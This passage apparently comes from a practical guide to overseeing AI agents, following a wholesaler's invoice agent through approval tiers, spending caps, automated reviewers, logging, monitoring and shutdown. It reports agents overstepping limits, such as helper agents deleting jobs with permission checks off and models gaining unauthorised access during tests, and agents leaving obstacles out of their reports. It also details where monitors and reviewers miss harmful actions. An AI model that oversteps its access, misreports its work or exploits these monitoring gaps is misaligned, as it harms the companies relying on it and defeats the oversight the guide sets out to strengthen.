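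The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. If an attacker sends the same text 1,000 times to a model that always responds to it the same way, either every copy works or none does, and the chance of any success stays at 0.1%. An attacker who learns from failures can do much better than the formula predicts, as happened with the reworded attacks on PIGuard. Once a wording works, it may work again the next day, or at every other company that uses the same model.

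The 63% is therefore an illustration, not a forecast, but it is a good reason to plan for a successful attack. An attacker who succeeded against the original agent could misuse every permission in the table, while one who succeeds against the redesigned agent can make the reader return false details for a single invoice.

### False data without an instruction

An attacker can also supply false details without planting any instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that settles disputes on an online marketplace. The platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence states that the authorised total is $1,074.99. If the agent believes the buyer's claim, it makes the kind of tool call its task requires, but with the wrong amount.

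The study tested 90 cases of this sort on five models. With no defence, 17.0% of attacks succeeded. Checking tool calls against a policy only reduced that to 15.4%, because the calls looked normal. A filter that removed suspicious text cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that specified an outcome for the agent to pursue, but only to 12.1% for attacks that misstated a fact.

In every case, the user had specified which source should settle the question, and the agents still sometimes relied on the wrong one. The wholesaler should therefore put that choice in code. The software takes the price from the purchase order, the quantity delivered from the warehouse record, and the account number from the supplier's record. If an invoice gives a new price of £46 for chairs and cites newly agreed terms, the software compares that price with the £42 on the order and holds the invoice.

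This works only where the company has its own record to compare. Zhang and colleagues distinguish an injection from plain misinformation, in which a source lies about something it has the authority to report. A cleaning company might bill the wholesaler for 40 hours under an open-ended order when its staff worked 30. If the invoice is the only record of the hours, it will pass every check in the redesigned agent, and a careful clerk would approve it too. Someone who was in the building has to confirm the hours.

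## Which actions need a person's approval, and which need only a limit?

The cleaning company's bill needs a person to confirm it, but most of the invoice agent's work does not. The agent looks things up, compares numbers and writes drafts. The wholesaler receives about 40 invoices each working day. If the agent makes ten tool calls for each, a clerk who had to approve every call would face 400 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, they would take 3 hours 20 minutes, as long as it would take to process all 40 invoices by hand at five minutes each.

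The company has to choose which actions need a person's approval. Many of the others can run within an exposure limit, which is a cap on how much an agent can spend, send or change in a given time. This limit is enforced outside the model.

### Sorting actions by what they can do

On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, issued a framework for its examiners that includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. It announced the framework in a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), the agency's new term for AI. The framework bases the tier on what could happen if the system failed, and gives little weight to how advanced the technology is. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal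 drafts. At the wholesaler, a twenty-line script that can release payments would need tighter control than Claude Fable 5.2 drafting letters for a clerk to send.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the factors that examiners may consider. Four of them are enough to sort most actions:

1. **Consequence:** what is the worst that one wrong action could plausibly do?
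2. **Reversibility:** can staff undo it without outside help, and for how long?
3. **Autonomy:** how much does the agent choose for itself, and does anyone check the result before it takes effect?
4. **Volume:** how often does the agent do it? An error of £20 on each of 10,000 invoices comes to £200,000.

High volume makes an action riskier, but it also makes approval less useful, because people who review hundreds of requests a day stop reading them carefully. Frequent actions therefore usually need a limit or an automatic check. Approval works better for actions that are rare and serious.

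The OCC's method rates a whole use of AI, such as "invoice processing". That is too coarse for deciding on approvals. A high rating for the invoice agent would put a person in front of every lookup, and a low one would let large debts through unseen. The wholesaler should rate each action separately. The four tiers here are its own, based on the OCC's factors:

- **Tier 1:** the agent acts freely, and the software logs it.
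- **Tier 2:** the agent acts within a limit.
- **Tier 3:** the agent waits for one person's approval.
- **Tier 4:** only people may act.

| Action | Worst plausible result | Can staff undo it? | How often | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a supplier, order or delivery | Agent reads a record it did not need | No | 120 a day | 1 |
| Draft an invoice in the ledger | Wrong draft | Yes | 40 a day | 1 |
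| Ask the warehouse about a delivery | Wasted staff time | No | 3 a day | 2 |
| Send a supplier a standard query | Confused supplier | No | 3 a day | 2 |
| Post a matched invoice | Wrong debt in the books | Until payment | 38 a day | 2 |
| Add a debt of up to £5,000 to the payment batch | Wrong or duplicate payment | Until Friday | 36 a day | 2 |
| Add a larger debt to the batch | Large wrong payment | Until Friday | 4 a day | 3 |
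| Post an invoice that does not match its order | Company accepts an overcharge | Until payment | 2 a day | 3 |
| Release the batch | A week's payments go wrong | Rarely | Weekly | 4 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Later payments go to a thief | Rarely, once money has left | 3 a month | 4 |

Lookups are in tier 1, even though a read can't be undone, because the permission table already limits what the agent can read. Larger debts need their own approval because the finance manager who releases the batch on Friday sees about 200 payments at once and will not study each one. The agent could previously post only matched invoices, so the wholesaler would have to add one permission to let it post an unmatched invoice after a person approves it.

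On these invented but plausible volumes, people approve six actions a day. They could spend three minutes on each and finish in 18 minutes.

### What an approver has to see

An approval gate holds an action until a person consents to it. Supervisors call this human-in-the-loop. The gate is useful only if the approver can see the exact action, its source and its effect.

A request that reads "The invoice agent wants to update the payment batch. Allow?" gives the finance manager none of these. A better request for the office chairs would show that the agent would add £8,400 for a named supplier, and whether that supplier's bank details have changed recently. It would include the invoice beside the order and the delivery record, with a warning that the money leaves on Friday and the bank may be unable to recall it.

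The agent software should build the approval request from the tool call and the company's own records. A summary written by the model is less safe, since a hijacked model could write a reassuring one. Approval should cover only the call shown, so the software should ask again if the amount later changes.

The agent software, as well as the model, should decide when to ask a person for approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that in tests, an early agent asked for confirmation before 100% of financial transactions, but before only 91% of all the actions where it should have asked. OpenAI considers the 91% an underestimate. Even so, an approval check in the software doesn't depend on the model asking.

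Under live supervision, which regulators call human-on-the-loop, a person watches the agent work and can step in, but does not approve each action. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC takes this to mean active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. On sensitive websites such as banks, OpenAI's 2025 agent had a "Watch Mode" that paused it if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Live supervision suits slow, unusual work, such as an agent's first attempt at clicking through old accounting software, but a person watching would have reacted too slowly to help PocketOS.

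### How carefully people approve

Coding agents provide the best data on approvals because they ask for so many. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless.

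The same article reports a more worrying experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of an ordinary one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

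The decline looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. Fatigue can't explain the poor result at the start, which may be partly due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny. The setting may also have contributed, since the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A finance manager approving real payments would probably do better than 17%, but nobody has measured by how much.

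People also turn off approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, automatic approval of every action becomes more common with experience, rising from roughly 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes this decline in a model of a human reviewer. Software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends the reviewer only the actions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold means the software lets fewer dangerous actions through without review, but the reviewer has more to read and so misses more of the dangerous ones it sends.

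Anthropic's figures show how much reviewer fatigue could matter. Suppose 10 of 400 daily requests are bad. A reviewer who catches 17% of the bad ones among the first 50 requests and 5% after that will catch 6.5% overall, or fewer than one of the ten. Now suppose a filter sends the reviewer only 40 requests but wrongly approves two of the bad ones. The reviewer sees the other eight while still fresh and catches 17% of them, or between one and two. The reviewer therefore catches more bad requests with the filter, even though it misses two. Both results are still poor, and a company that expects its approvers to do much better should test them by occasionally planting a bad request.

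How a company asks for approval may matter as well as how often it asks. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. These figures suggest that people read the plans, but they don't measure how often people spot danger, because some rejections must be ordinary changes of mind about the work. At the wholesaler, one request to approve the whole plan for handling a disputed invoice is likely to get more thought than five requests to approve its separate steps.

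### Limits that work when nobody is looking

An exposure limit does not depend on anyone's attention. Suppose the wholesaler later lets its agent pay small invoices directly, without waiting for Friday. The most it can lose to a fault or a hijacking is:

greatest loss = cap per payment × payments per hour × hours until stopped

With a cap of £5,000 per payment, 12 payments an hour and two hours until someone stops the agent, the wholesaler could lose at most 5,000 × 12 × 2 = £120,000. The likely loss is much smaller, because this figure assumes that every payment is wrong, reaches the cap and is never recovered. The wholesaler should still ask whether it could survive losing the full amount.

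The time until someone stops the agent is usually the hardest of the three numbers to know. If a fault starts at 6 pm on Friday and nobody notices until 8 am on Monday, the agent has had 62 hours and could lose up to £3.72 million. With a further cap of £30,000 a day, it could lose at most £120,000 over the four calendar days from Friday to Monday, even if nobody noticed until the end of Monday.

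Careless counting can make a limit ineffective. If the counter resets on the hour, an agent could make 12 payments at 9.59, 12 more at 10.00 and another 12 at 11.00, for a total of 36 payments, or £180,000, in just over an hour. Counting the payments in the previous 60 minutes would prevent most of this excess. If the wholesaler runs five copies of the agent, they should all share one counter, because separate counters would make the maximum loss five times as high.

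A limit will sometimes stop legitimate payments, for example when invoices pile up at the end of the year. The agent software should then hold the remaining payments and ask a person, who can raise the limit for the day. The agent should not be able to raise the limit itself.

Three other controls work alongside a cap.

**Delayed execution** gives people time to cancel. If the bank holds each of the agent's payments for 24 hours and someone spots the fault after two hours, they can cancel the payments before any money is lost. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works the same way. A delay doesn't help if nobody checks during that time, and it makes urgent payments harder.

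**A list of approved payees** lets the agent pay only the suppliers on it. *Running Codex safely* describes a similar rule that OpenAI applies to its coding agent's internet access. The agent can reach expected destinations, cannot reach blocked ones and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. A payee list doesn't prevent a duplicate payment or an overcharge by a genuine supplier. It also gives a fraudster a strong reason to get onto the list or alter an entry, which is why changes to bank details are in tier 4.

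**Two-person approval** can still miss most bad requests if both people are inattentive. If each caught 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and they worked independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. Real colleagues may do worse because each relies on the other. The wholesaler should keep two-person approval for a few decisions and give the two people different jobs. For a change of bank details, one can make the confirming phone call while the other checks the request against the supplier's past correspondence.

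### Automated reviewers in place of people

An automated reviewer is a model that approves or blocks another agent's actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the one in OpenAI's Codex. In their illustration, the agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can work freely. Without the reviewer, the other 720 would each have interrupted a person. The reviewer approves 713 of them and denies 7. The agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stops to ask a person after the other three, so the person is interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

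The reviewer also has a narrower job than the agent, with no task of its own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad action. The drawback is that the reviewer sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favorable results, from tests of the reviewers in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The table compares these results with those from the developers' own tests.

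| Test | Bad actions approved | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | Not measured |
| Claude Code: 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% |
| Codex: artificial cases of overreach | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| All three products: vague requests | 54–93% | 10–37% |
| All three products: same actions, with the permitted scope stated | 8–26% | 2–3% |

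The first row is the main evidence for automated reviewers, because the human testers approved 86.4% of the same commands. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. The reviewer did not get worse as sessions grew longer.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This comparison is weaker because people may choose manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions.

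The 17% miss rate in the second row comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history.

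The vague requests in the fourth row show the same weakness on a larger scale. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read, so no reviewer could have known it. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating whose files the agent could delete and in which environment, the reviewers missed far fewer bad actions and blocked fewer good ones. They derived those sentences from the test's answer key, so a company's own rules will leave more gaps.

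A stronger reviewing model did not help in the same way. For Codex, it approved 82 of 84 bad actions, while the standard model approved 77. For Claude Code, the number of bad actions missed fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in its second, more careful stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The number of legitimate actions blocked also rose, from 23 of 224 to 134.

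In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) found that adding examples of what each rule does and does not cover raised the share of violations caught by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, depending on the model. For one model, the share of harmless actions interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno works for a company that sells approval software, and the test used invented tool calls, but the result agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that written boundaries matter.

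Automated reviewers can be inconsistent as well as wrong. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's reviewer the same 24 bad actions three times, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16. Fixed checks in the agent software don't vary, and they can do most of a reviewer's work for an invoice agent with a few tools. Automated reviewers are more useful for agents that write code or repair servers, where nobody can list the acceptable commands in advance.

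*RADAR at Meta* (2026) reports that Meta's automated review system examined more than 535,000 code changes and released more than 331,000 of them. The released changes had one-fiftieth as many production incidents per change as code that people reviewed. Because the system selects changes by risk, people presumably reviewed the harder ones, so the result is better evidence for sorting changes by risk than for automated review being fifty times as reliable as human review.

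### What developers advise for current models

Developers have moved away from frequent approvals. Anthropic made the automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans in August 2026. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The reviewer is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. These are much like the wholesaler's tier 4.

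Neither developer recommends automated review for everything. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect automated reviewers ever to provide firm guarantees, and say that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands. The wholesaler could reasonably use an automated reviewer as an extra check on tier 2, where staff can undo most mistakes, and to warn the approver in tier 3, but the reviewer should not replace the finance manager.

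Newer models can also request approval too often. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists unnecessary approval requests among the behaviours customers may need to correct, and tells them to review instructions written for earlier models. The wholesaler's prompt might still contain a cautious instruction from the first month, such as "always check with a clerk before posting". Once the agent software enforces the tiers, that line adds no protection and could bring back dozens of requests a day, so the wholesaler should delete it.

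## How should running agents be watched and stopped?

Some mistakes will get past the approvals and limits. The wholesaler then has to notice that something is wrong, stop the agent and work out what it did, and all of that depends on a trustworthy record.

### What the record must contain

Suppose the supplier of the office chairs says it never received its £8,400, although the ledger shows the invoice as paid. An auditor has to reconstruct the agent's part in the payment. One entry in the agent's log might look like this:

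| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person represented | Dana, accounts payable | For whom was the agent acting? |
| Versions | Exact model, prompt 14, agent software 3.2 | Did the fault begin with an update? |
| Material read | Message 881, its PDF, the order and the delivery record | Did a document mislead the model? |
| Tool call | Add £8,400 for this supplier to Friday's batch | What exactly did the agent request? |
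| Permission decision | Held for approval because it exceeds £5,000 | Did the controls work? |
| Approval | Finance manager, 10.12, with a copy of the request | What did the approver see? |
| Result | The ledger's confirmation number | Did the action happen? |

Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, based on their work at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois where agents help run the instruments. They recommend keeping a searchable log of every tool call, including its inputs, its result, the caller's identity and any intervention by an operator.

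A log can easily record the wrong model version. Du and colleagues describe agent software that switches to a backup model when it can't reach the preferred one, and they want users to see or approve the switch. A log that copies the model's name from a settings file would miss that switch. The log should also include refused tool calls, since repeated refusals may be the first sign that an agent is trying to get around an obstacle.

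### Keeping the record away from the agent

The agent software and the target systems should write the log to a server where the agent's credential can add entries but can't change or delete them. Otherwise a hijacked agent could erase the evidence, and EFR's example invoice contains a hidden instruction to do this. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also raises the question of whether investigators can trust the logs after an attack. The agent's administrator shouldn't control the log either.

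Even a secure log is useless for agents it doesn't cover. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own account, describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start helper agents with their permission checks turned off, and one helper deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes the helper was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because neither its logging nor its monitoring covered that employee's agents.

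A log can also stop without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate its models' answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off their logging, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. A setting that turns off a control should therefore never turn off its log as well. The wholesaler can add a check that compares the number of entries the agent posted in the ledger with the number in the log and raises an alarm if they differ.

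### Privacy and retention

A complete log contains a lot of personal data, including suppliers' names, sole traders' bank details and a minute-by-minute record of Dana's working day. UK data protection law lets a company keep personal data only as long as necessary for the purpose it is used for, while tax rules generally require the company to keep accounting records for six years.

The wholesaler can deal with this by storing the emails and PDFs separately from the log entries that refer to them. It might delete its extra copies of the emails after a year and keep the entries, with account numbers masked, for six years. Each entry can include a fingerprint, a short code computed from the original document. An altered file would produce a different code, so an auditor can use the fingerprint to check a copy the supplier provides later. Only a few people should be able to open the full text.

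Deleting transcripts early protects people's privacy but can destroy evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had been involved in a security incident that January. A 90-day retention rule would have deleted the transcripts of the incident before the search.

The model's developer may keep a copy too, but a customer shouldn't rely on it. According to rud.is, Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers whose current agreements bar it from keeping any. Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests, and says that looking across requests has helped it catch intruders who were using a customer's stolen account against that customer's own systems. That is a benefit, but a company with strict confidentiality duties may reasonably refuse to let its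 data be kept, and 30 days is too short for an annual audit.

### Rules, statistics and a second model

Fixed rules are the cheapest way to watch an agent. The wholesaler could set an alarm for any attempt to use the agent's credential for a forbidden action, or for two ledger entries with the same supplier, invoice number and amount. Such rules are predictable and rarely raise false alarms, but they catch only the problems somebody anticipated.

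Statistical alarms compare the agent's activity with its own past. For example, the wholesaler's agent normally asks the warehouse about 3 of its 40 daily invoices. If the warehouse system fails and the agent skips the delivery check, the queries stop, although no single posting looks wrong. If invoices are independent, a day without a query means little, since it would happen by chance on about 4% of days (0.925^40), but 200 invoices in a row without one would happen by chance only about once in 6 million times. Statistical alarms are therefore good at finding repeated faults but poor at finding a single fraudulent payment, and a seasonal rush can set them off.

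A second model can read the agent's activity and judge whether it makes sense for the task. It might flag that an agent processing a chair invoice has started reading staff contracts, even if nobody wrote a rule about that. But it costs more to run and makes its own mistakes. In 2025 Anthropic studied a cheaper arrangement in which a simple filter clears material that is almost certainly safe and a stronger model examines the rest.

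A company's existing monitoring may not be adequate for agents. Eykholt and colleagues describe a development team whose logging and monitoring, built for ordinary applications, were insufficient for an agent that writes and runs new code in response to outside text.

When monitoring happens matters as much as how it is done. Most monitoring by a second model is offline, meaning it examines actions after they have happened. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview calls offline monitoring "an unsuitable mitigation" for irreversible actions. An offline monitor could have shown PocketOS's founder why the database was gone, but only a check before the tool call could have saved it.

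### How Anthropic watches its own agents

Anthropic's August 2026 report, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes in unusual detail how the company monitors the agents its staff use. One Claude model reads what the agents write, including their reasoning. A second also reads the material the agents received. This second model reviews everything the first flags, a quarter of the potentially consequential tool calls from the most common coding agents, and much smaller samples of other traffic. Both check for serious departures from the user's wishes, deception, sabotage and attempts to weaken security.

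Other software then removes common false alarms and summarises the most worrying cases. Researchers read about 50 agent runs a week and investigate some further.

Anthropic published these detection figures in April, for an earlier version of the system:

| Material | Flagged by the monitor that reads only the agent's output | Flagged by the monitor that also reads its input |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in which an agent pursues a hidden side task | 96–97% | 94–97% |
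| Invented examples of dangerous behaviour (a different set for each monitor) | 72% | 100% |
| Real cases of reckless or insecure behaviour | Not reported | 5 of 7 |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1.2% | 1% |

The real cases are the most relevant to other companies, but they are also the fewest, so their true rate could be well above or below 5 in 7. Nearly all the flags in the last row are presumably false alarms.

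These figures mostly cover the first stage, but a flag helps only if a person eventually sees it. Anthropic's second stage removed 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads inputs. In a small test, it forwarded 4 of 5 planted transcripts. It did not forward two real incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, even though the first stage had flagged them. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on the most dangerous behaviour. An ordinary company would want to know about accidental deletions first, so it should tune its filters to catch the losses it fears.

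Mowshowitz finds the same weakness in the August figures, where the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also removed most of the true alarms on two of the test sets. He also argues that every kind of output should have some random chance of review, however harmless it seems.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends that developers report how much activity they monitor, what share of test attacks reaches a human reviewer, what share the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. A company buying a monitoring product could ask its vendor for the same four numbers.

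A monitor that examines a random quarter of an agent's consequential tool calls has a 99.7% chance of examining at least one of 20 harmful calls (1 − 0.75^20), but only a 25% chance of examining a single harmful one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company extended offline monitoring to most of its internal agent use after several incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company also built a real-time monitor for its security tests that blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries to escape the test environment.

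### Nine real alarms among a thousand

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but it produces a lot of work when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a large company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- true alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Staff receive about 1,009 alarms a day, and fewer than 1 in 100 is real. Checking them all takes about 50 hours at three minutes each. Cutthe monitor's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, and there would be 900 fewer false alarms a day, whereas improving its detection rate from 90% to 99% would add about one true alarm.

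A second stage like Anthropic's, which removes 95% of false alarms and keeps four-fifths of true ones, would leave staff with about 50 false alarms and 7 true ones. They could check these in under three hours, but the monitor as a whole would miss 3 of the 10 harmful actions instead of 1.

The company can also monitor only the actions that change something. If 2,000 of the 100,000 actions do, and these include all the harmful ones, the original monitor would raise about 20 false alarms and 9 true ones. But some harmful actions only read data, so the company should still check a sample of the rest.

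Anthropic faced an extreme version of this problem when it searched about 481 million stored transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet during tests. The first scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), more than any team of people could have read. A Claude model reviewed those, and the search turned up the four incidents already known.

The wholesaler's problem is much smaller because its agent makes only about 400 tool calls a day. A 1% false-alarm rate would mean four false alarms a day, which would take staff 12 minutes to check. But if a harmful action happens once a month, staff will see more than 80 false alarms for each real one, and they may start dismissing every alarm. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms in a related system, which checks the tasks used to train the company's models. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing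 a warning. The wholesaler could require a written reason for each dismissal and, as with approvals, occasionally plant a test case.

### Checking the agent's account against other records

An agent's report on its own work is model-generated text, and some current models tend to leave out obstacles. Du and colleagues say that an agent's claim that it has finished must not replace the record from the system that carried out the work.

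Suppose the wholesaler's agent reports one evening that it posted 38 invoices. A separate program, with read-only access and no language model, can test that claim in three comparisons:

1. It compares the report with the log. The log shows 38 confirmed postings, but also three tool calls that timed out before the agent tried again.
2. It compares the log with the ledger. The ledger contains 41 new entries, because the three calls that seemed to fail had in fact gone through.
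3. After Friday's payments, it compares the ledger with the bank statement, including the account number that received each payment.

The agent has not lied in this example, since it never received the three confirmations. Du and colleagues give the general rule that a system may have accepted a request even if it never replied, so the software should check before resending it.

The bank statement is the strongest of these records because the bank produces it and the agent can't edit it. Even so, matching records can all be wrong. If a fraudster changed a supplier's account number before the payment, the ledger and the statement will still agree. The program should therefore compare the account that received the money with a separate list of numbers that staff have confirmed by phone. Suppliers' monthly statements are another useful check because they show which debts the supplier thinks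 are unpaid.

The same approach works outside finance. If an agent reports that it has repaired a server, a monitoring program should request a page from that server. If it reports a successful backup, someone should restore a file from that backup.

These comparisons show whether an action happened, but not whether it was right. An invoice posted to the wrong accounting code will pass all of them, so a clerk should also redo a random sample of entries from the original documents. If 1% of entries are wrong, a sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one wrong entry, while a sample of 100 has a 63% chance.

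### Lessons from agents that control equipment

A wrong command to a scientific instrument can damage it in seconds, so its operators can't wait for a monitor to raise an alarm. Agents at the Advanced Photon Source help run X-ray microscopes by moving motors, opening shutters and collecting images. Du and colleagues advise treating such an agent as a fallible operator and never as the safety system. They place limits on movement, speed and exposure in the equipment's built-in software or its control system where possible, and otherwise in the fixed code of the tools. A command outside these limits fails before it reaches the hardware.

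They also recommend putting a gateway, a separate program that filters commands, between the agents and the control system. By default, the gateway lets agents read a named set of values but not change them, and it allows changes only to the values a particular job needs. It works the same way with any agent software, and changing the agent's code can't remove it. It can also limit how fast commands arrive.

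A lock prevents an agent and a scientist from moving the same instrument at once. Only the holder of the lock can give commands, the lock expires safely if its holder crashes, and an operator can take it away at any time. But the lock only works for programs that check it, so if a scientist's older program sends commands directly to the motor, they can still conflict with the agent's.

Much of this would suit the wholesaler. A gateway in front of the accounting system could enforce the agent's permission table, and a lock on the payment batch would stop a clerk and the agent from editing it at the same time. Du and colleagues also give agents whole operations, such as "acquire an image", instead of separate commands for the motor, shutter and detector. Similarly, a "post invoice" tool is safer than direct access to the ledger's tables.

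Numerical limits are less effective for payments than for motors. An engineer can calculate how far a motor may safely travel, but no range of amounts separates correct invoices from incorrect ones. A payment of £8,400 to the wrong company would be within any numerical limit the wholesaler might set, so the wholesaler also needs matching and reconciliation.

### Stopping the agent and recovering

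Suppose the ledger slows down one Tuesday morning, and the agent retries every posting that times out. At 10.40 the rule against duplicates raises an alarm, and Dana opens the ledger and finds 60 duplicate entries.

Dana uses the stop control, which prevents the agent software from starting any new tool call. Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window would be much less reliable, since the model might continue anyway. Any clerk should be able to stop the agent, because a needless stop only delays some invoices by an hour. Only the manager who owns the process should be able to restart it. Where a half-finished step could do damage, as with an instrument or a database upgrade, the stop control should first bring the system to a safe state.

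The IT department then cancels the agent's credentials. If the ledger doesn't check for cancellations, a ten-minute token may keep working until it expires, so the department also disables the agent's account in the ledger. It does the same for the mailbox, the payment batch and any second agent that received a token. This takes minutes if the company, unlike Binance, has already prepared the procedure and a list of accounts.

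Work may still be waiting in queues. The ledger might have repeated postings to process, the mail server might be holding messages, and Friday's batch already contains some of the duplicate debts. Staff should freeze these items without deleting them, since some are legitimate and all are evidence. Du and colleagues warn against reporting a cancellation as complete before the system has confirmed it. If a payment has already reached the bank, someone has to phone the bank and get an answer.

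Next, staff copy the log and list everything the agent did after its last correct posting, so they can choose how to repair the damage. Restoring the whole ledger from Monday night's backup would remove the duplicates, but also everything the clerks entered on Tuesday morning, so posting 60 correcting entries is better here.

If the agent had deleted the ledger, the backup would be essential. It must be kept apart from the live data, in a separate account whose credentials the agent can't find or use. PocketOS's backup wasn't kept apart from its live data. Preferably, the storage would also block deletions for a fixed period, even by an administrator. The backup's age determines how much work is lost. With nightly backups, a failure at 4 pm would wipe out the day's entries. Hourly backups would reduce the loss to an hour's entries but need more storage.

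Meanwhile, clerks can process the day's 40 invoices by hand in a little over three hours, starting with those due soonest. This works only if they still know how and have the logins. Relying on clerks as the fallback also limits how much work the wholesaler should give the agent. If the agent handled 100,000 tasks a year, a day's work would be about 400 tasks, or 33 hours by hand, and the wholesaler would need another fallback, such as an agreement with its main suppliers to accept late payment.

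The manager restarts the agent only after someone has found the cause and tested the repair. For the first day after the restart, the agent might only draft invoices for a clerk to post.

A company can automate the first step, but should choose the trigger carefully. If every flag from a second model stopped the wholesaler's agent, a 1% false-alarm rate would stop it about four times a day. A breach of a fixed rule, such as an attempt to change bank details, is a better reason to stop the agent automatically. A flag from the second model could hold only the flagged action until a person has looked at it.

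### Rehearsal

Dehghantanha lists time-to-contain, the time needed to bring an attack under control, as one measure of an agent's security. The earlier formula for the greatest possible loss also uses this time, which the wholesaler can only guess until it has tried to contain an attack.

A company can rehearse a shutdown on the test system first, and later stop the real agent at a quiet time. Someone should announce a fault and time the staff on duty as they deal with it, preferably on a day when the person who built the agent is away. The staff should stop the agent, confirm that its old credentials fail, find the queued items, restore a backup to a spare machine and process ten invoices by hand.

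A rehearsal might take four people half a day, which is a noticeable amount of time for a small finance department. Twice a year is probably enough if little changes. The wholesaler should also rehearse whenever it connects the agent to another system, because the list of accounts to disable will then be out of date.

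## What changes when the agent serves a customer, or belongs to one?

The wholesaler knows the people its invoice agent works for and can train or discipline them, but it has no such control over the public. If it puts an agent in its web shop to answer questions about orders, strangers will give that agent instructions all day, and some will send their own agents to do so.

### What the shop's agent may say and do

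If someone writes that she is Priya from Hill Street Dental and asks where her chairs are, the model can't tell whether she is Priya. The web shop's login should establish who the customer is, and the agent software, not the model, should add the customer ID to every lookup. The model's order tool then returns only that customer's orders. Questions about opening hours need no login. A change of delivery address should require a further check, such as a code sent to the phone number on file, although a genuine customer with a new phone number will fail it and need a clerk's help.

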